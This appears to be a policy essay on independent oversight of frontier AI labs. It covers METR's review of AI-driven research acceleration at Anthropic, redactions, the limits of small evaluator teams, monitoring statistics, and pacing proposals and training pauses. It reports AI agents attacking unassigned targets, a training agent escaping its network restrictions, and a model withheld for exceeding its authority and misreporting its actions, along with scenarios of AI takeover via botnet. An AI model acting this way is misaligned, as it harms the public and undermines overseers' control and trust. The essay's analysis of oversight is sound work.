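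METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The figure matters because an AI-driven doubling of progress would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. By that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

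In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below twofold, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above twofold plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

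This is strong evidence for giving reviewers inside access. Readers of the public report could not have discovered, even by carefully comparing it with earlier reports, that the private report's conclusion about the same threshold was less certain.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), arguing that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

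Cotra also explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the necessary speed-up is the square of that figure:

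(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times.

Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Her new estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which makes those polls look less absurd. But her estimate depends on a very simple model, and METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

There is good reason to doubt that the true acceleration is as high as 1.9. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 gave a lower figure, 1.7, because it left out the newest internal models. However,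 further automation could push future acceleration above 1.9.

A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company is above or below the threshold of two. More access might narrow the interval a little, but some of the uncertainty comes from choosing which benchmarks to use and which period to compare with. Since it is this hard to tell whether the company has crossed the threshold, Anthropic would do better to put the matching safeguards in place early than to wait for an estimate clearly above two.

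METR published its findings on 5 November, a week after it stopped work, which is quick for a study of that size. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later, and METR's estimate is directly relevant to the judgment about automated research in the model's card. But Anthropic already had a newer internal model, so even an accurate card for Mythos 5.2 would not have described the strongest system Anthropic's researchers had.

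Faster progress also makes each review go out of date sooner. Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its pace before October 2025, so a quarterly report covers nearly as much change as a twice-yearly report did then. Rodriguez argues that faster cycles also leave less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor. METR avoided part of the problem by studying models months before the public might see them, but Anthropic kept training new models while METR worked.

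### What a small team can cover

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that large banks have teams of examiners with decades of practice, while METR's team at Anthropic will spend most of its time keeping up with what the company produces. Krell still wanted the arrangement to go ahead as a pilot whose staff should grow with the models' abilities.

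Anthropic's monitoring figures confirm his point about the volume. The company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August. Its software blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers.

Six people could read all 50 cases each week, about eight apiece. But they would see only the cases Anthropic's own software had picked out, not the ones it missed, so they also need to draw random samples and test the monitors directly, as METR did in March. One person found real flaws that way in three weeks, which is the best reply to Krell. But a small team can honestly promise only to find some flaws, because showing that few remain is far harder.

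Embedded work is growing quickly. Apollo's six people for four months come to roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's March pilot. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have to move staff away from pre-launch testing to do this work. METR and Apollo both do such testing, so embedded work could lengthen the wait for pre-launch tests while shortening another queue.

### How much the company controls

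The most serious objection to METR's work at Anthropic is that the public could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, including most of the case for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI.

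Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

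His argument is reasonable for details of research methods, but it doesn't justify making every independent expert rely on METR's reading of evidence that METR found ambiguous. Anthropic could show the unredacted report to a second evaluator, under the same confidentiality rules, and let that evaluator publish whether it agreed with METR. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Those terms were much better than the terms of the summer review at OpenAI, where readers couldn't tell what was missing.

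Critics of OpenAI's arrangement have objected mainly to how little access evaluators get. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that the agreements signed on 16 November are short pilots that exclude the company's Slack messages and limit which staff the evaluators can talk to. None of the four pilots is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than the one they agreed on.

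Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, argued that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says it wrote the rules with the evaluators' input to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to hold a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the work but judged that it does not meet Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, and whether the next phase widens access will show how seriously OpenAI takes that promise.

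Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Having evaluators work on site can reduce that risk, since the company controls the equipment. During the summer review, OpenAI escorted the METR and Redwood researchers and lent them devices that never left the premises. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival, similar to the one year some senior US bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. They argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

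A company may also fear creating documents that a court could force it to disclose. After a breach at the US bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Agreements can require evaluators to tell the company about such a demand and seek confidential treatment, but they can't remove the risk, some of which comes with any independent review.

Evaluators depend on the company for access and often for computing. A team that shares an office with the company for years may also come to share the company's views. Rotating staff and having colleagues outside the company review the findings both help with this. Neither measure stops the company from declining to renew an evaluator's contract. The relationship can become very close, as when OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four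 assessors.

A US bank can't dismiss its examiners over findings it dislikes, but Anthropic and OpenAI can let a voluntary arrangement with outside evaluators lapse. They could make that harder by writing continuous access and the evaluators' right to publish into their safety frameworks, which SB 53 would then require them to follow.

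## Slowing the launches so that review can catch up

Companies can also lighten the review load by launching less often. In the earlier worked example, a single team could keep up if each company launched every twelve weeks instead of every ten. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development in the autumn of 2026. The steps their companies have taken since then mostly delay training or internal use, which gives reviewers little extra time with a finished model.

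### Amodei's argument

In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

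Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed the letter, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

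He thought earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Today's models can, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
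2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though it wouldn't slow anything down itself. Amodei also wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to safeguard models and letting outside evaluators confirm the result. This would help reviewers a great deal if he specified how many days are adequate.

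Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The second and third steps need government help, so this opposition matters more than the executives' support.

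*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI self-improvement and of frontier development generally. Its most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

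### What the companies have done

The table lists the delays that the two companies have announced since the summer.

| Company | Action | Stage delayed | Does it give reviewers more time with a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold | Training | Not directly |
| Anthropic, summer | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Training | Not directly |
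| OpenAI, September | Stopped training, evaluations and tool use with its strongest models | Training, testing and internal use | No |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Only for evaluators with access to it |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January | Training | No, because the model doesn't exist yet |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse | Release | Yes, for evaluators with access |
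| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Internal use | Up to ten business days, for evaluators with access |

OpenAI's September halt came after an agent in training got round its network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Reviewers can lose time in a halt like this, since OpenAI stopped evaluations as well as training.

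GPT-6.1 Astra was a different model, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. For the single team in the worked example, one cancelled flagship offsets 20 weeks of backlog growth. But OpenAI expected to reuse the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Reviewers of later GPT-6 models therefore have good reason to ask whether those models share that base and how OpenAI fixed the two faults.

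Anthropic's pause on general release could help reviewers most, though it has no end date and the company decides when its misuse detection is good enough. Anthropic could still offer a model to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview. The 14-day wait has no effect until Anthropic finishes another model that advances the frontier. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and safety research is exempt.

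Other commitments are still only proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

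OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for a safety review, because later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

### The autumn launches

None of this had visibly slowed the launches by mid-November. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra had followed by 17 November. That is four flagships in 66 days, or 0.42 a week, compared with 0.30 a week over the whole period since Fable 5. There would probably have been five if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

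Nine weeks is a short period, and the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September. Anthropic announced its pause on general release after the last of these launches, so it is too early to judge that pause. But the autumn launches show that a company can slow some of its training and still launch flagships on its usual schedule.

The delay to pretraining could eventually reduce the review backlog. If it postponed one Anthropic flagship by six weeks, reviewers would have 0.6 fewer launches to review (6 weeks × 0.1 launches per week). For the single team in the example, this would offset 12 weeks of backlog growth. Anthropic could cancel this benefit by releasing more versions of its existing models in the meantime.

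If all three companies held each finished model for an extra four weeks before launch, evaluators with early access would have four more weeks to find problems before the public got it. But once every launch had moved back, there would still be three launches every ten weeks, and a backlog would grow as fast as before.

### What the two-to-three-day estimate means

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much Anthropic's measures would slow progress towards dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining would slow this progress by only two to three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study waiting periods, so their figures do not independently confirm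 the group's estimates.

| Measure | AI Futures Project, median delay | Gould and Bostock, delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

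The six-week pause is estimated to cause a delay of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The estimate implies that only 5% to 7% of the six weeks will remain as delay. Amodei and the estimate could both be right, because Anthropic's next model could arrive weeks late while dangerous capabilities arrive almost on time.

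The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and the delays add up. The effect is still limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

These figures come from a simulation of when AI will reach certain capabilities. They are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimate for pretraining is slightly too low. They are a good reason not to describe the delay as a six-week slowdown in AI progress, but they don't measure whether Anthropic's model will be harder to steal or better aligned, which was the purpose of the delay. They also don't count any time that evaluators gain for writing tests or clearing a backlog.

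### Rivals and competition law

A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

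This objection is usually about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from US models and research. If US companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them, and the true gap might hardly change. The evidence on how much China gains this way is thin, and the argument works only if nobody steals the withheld models. Still, the US may lose less ground to China by testing longer before release than many people assume.

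Delaying a launch doesn't help Anthropic if Google launches first. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, which makes it hard for the companies to wait together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. When Anthropic disclosed its summer training pause, it called for a "lawful, verifiable" mechanism (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

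A legal minimum for testing would avoid the problem, because no company would need an agreement with its rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that large companies would write the rules and shut out new competitors. This is a real risk with detailed licensing rules, but a smaller one with a simple requirement for 20 business days of testing that applies only to large developers. Without such a law, a shared testing standard is probably easier to defend than a shared launch calendar.

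### Who loses while a model waits

Withholding a model also delays its benefits. Amodei takes this seriously, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, supports preparing the option to pace AI, but Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* against taking a slowdown lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

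Rodriguez replies that people could go on using today's models and are nowhere near getting the most out of them. How much people lose by waiting also depends on which stage a company delays. If it holds each finished model for four weeks, users get every improvement four weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow unless research slows too. People could lose much more from a long pause in research.

A hold on release also leaves the strongest models with the company and its chosen partners. If the company keeps a model for months, its staff benefit from it while independent researchers can't test it, so a hold can reduce outside review unless the company gives evaluators access from the first day. A matching limit on internal use would stop the company from gaining too much from the wait. Anthropic's rule limits internal use only for capabilities research, and only for 14 days.

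### Whether anyone uses the time

Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time under the 2023 proposals. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to areas such as security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. UA.News reports that the company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. These are sensible uses of the time, but none gives outside evaluators longer with a model.

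Reviewers can get little time with a model even when its launch is delayed. OpenAI took several extra weeks to strengthen GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, yet Apollo Research and SecureBio each had less than a week with the model. OpenAI could have given both a late checkpoint during the delay.

More time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find every flaw. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. Amazon's researchers got past some of the safeguards in the public version, Fable 5, within two days of its release.

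Outsiders also can't easily verify a delay to training. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic about its length and results. Embedded evaluators could check both if their agreement allowed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies should use the time to add serious preventive controls.

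### Critics who want much more

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. If negotiations failed, he would want the US to resume research and development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

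The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If he is right, even a 90-day wait would be far too short.

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's legislative principles but doubts that they would constrain the leading companies. These companies already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring both would change little unless a bad result could stop a launch. Amodei does want the government to be able to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland also supports that power but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He sees more promise in capping the computing power companies use for AI research, which would slow them without requiring anyone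 to decide whether a particular model is safe.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a full pause would be a mistake because development could later resume in worse conditions. He prefers pacing but complains that nobody has defined how it would work. The proposed 60-day wait is at least specific enough to plan a review around. It contains about 42 business days, enough for two of the EU's suggested 20-day testing periods. Evaluators who got the model on the first day could therefore test it, report problems and retest the fixes. However, the wait would restrict only research on future models, so the company could still launch the model to the public on day one.
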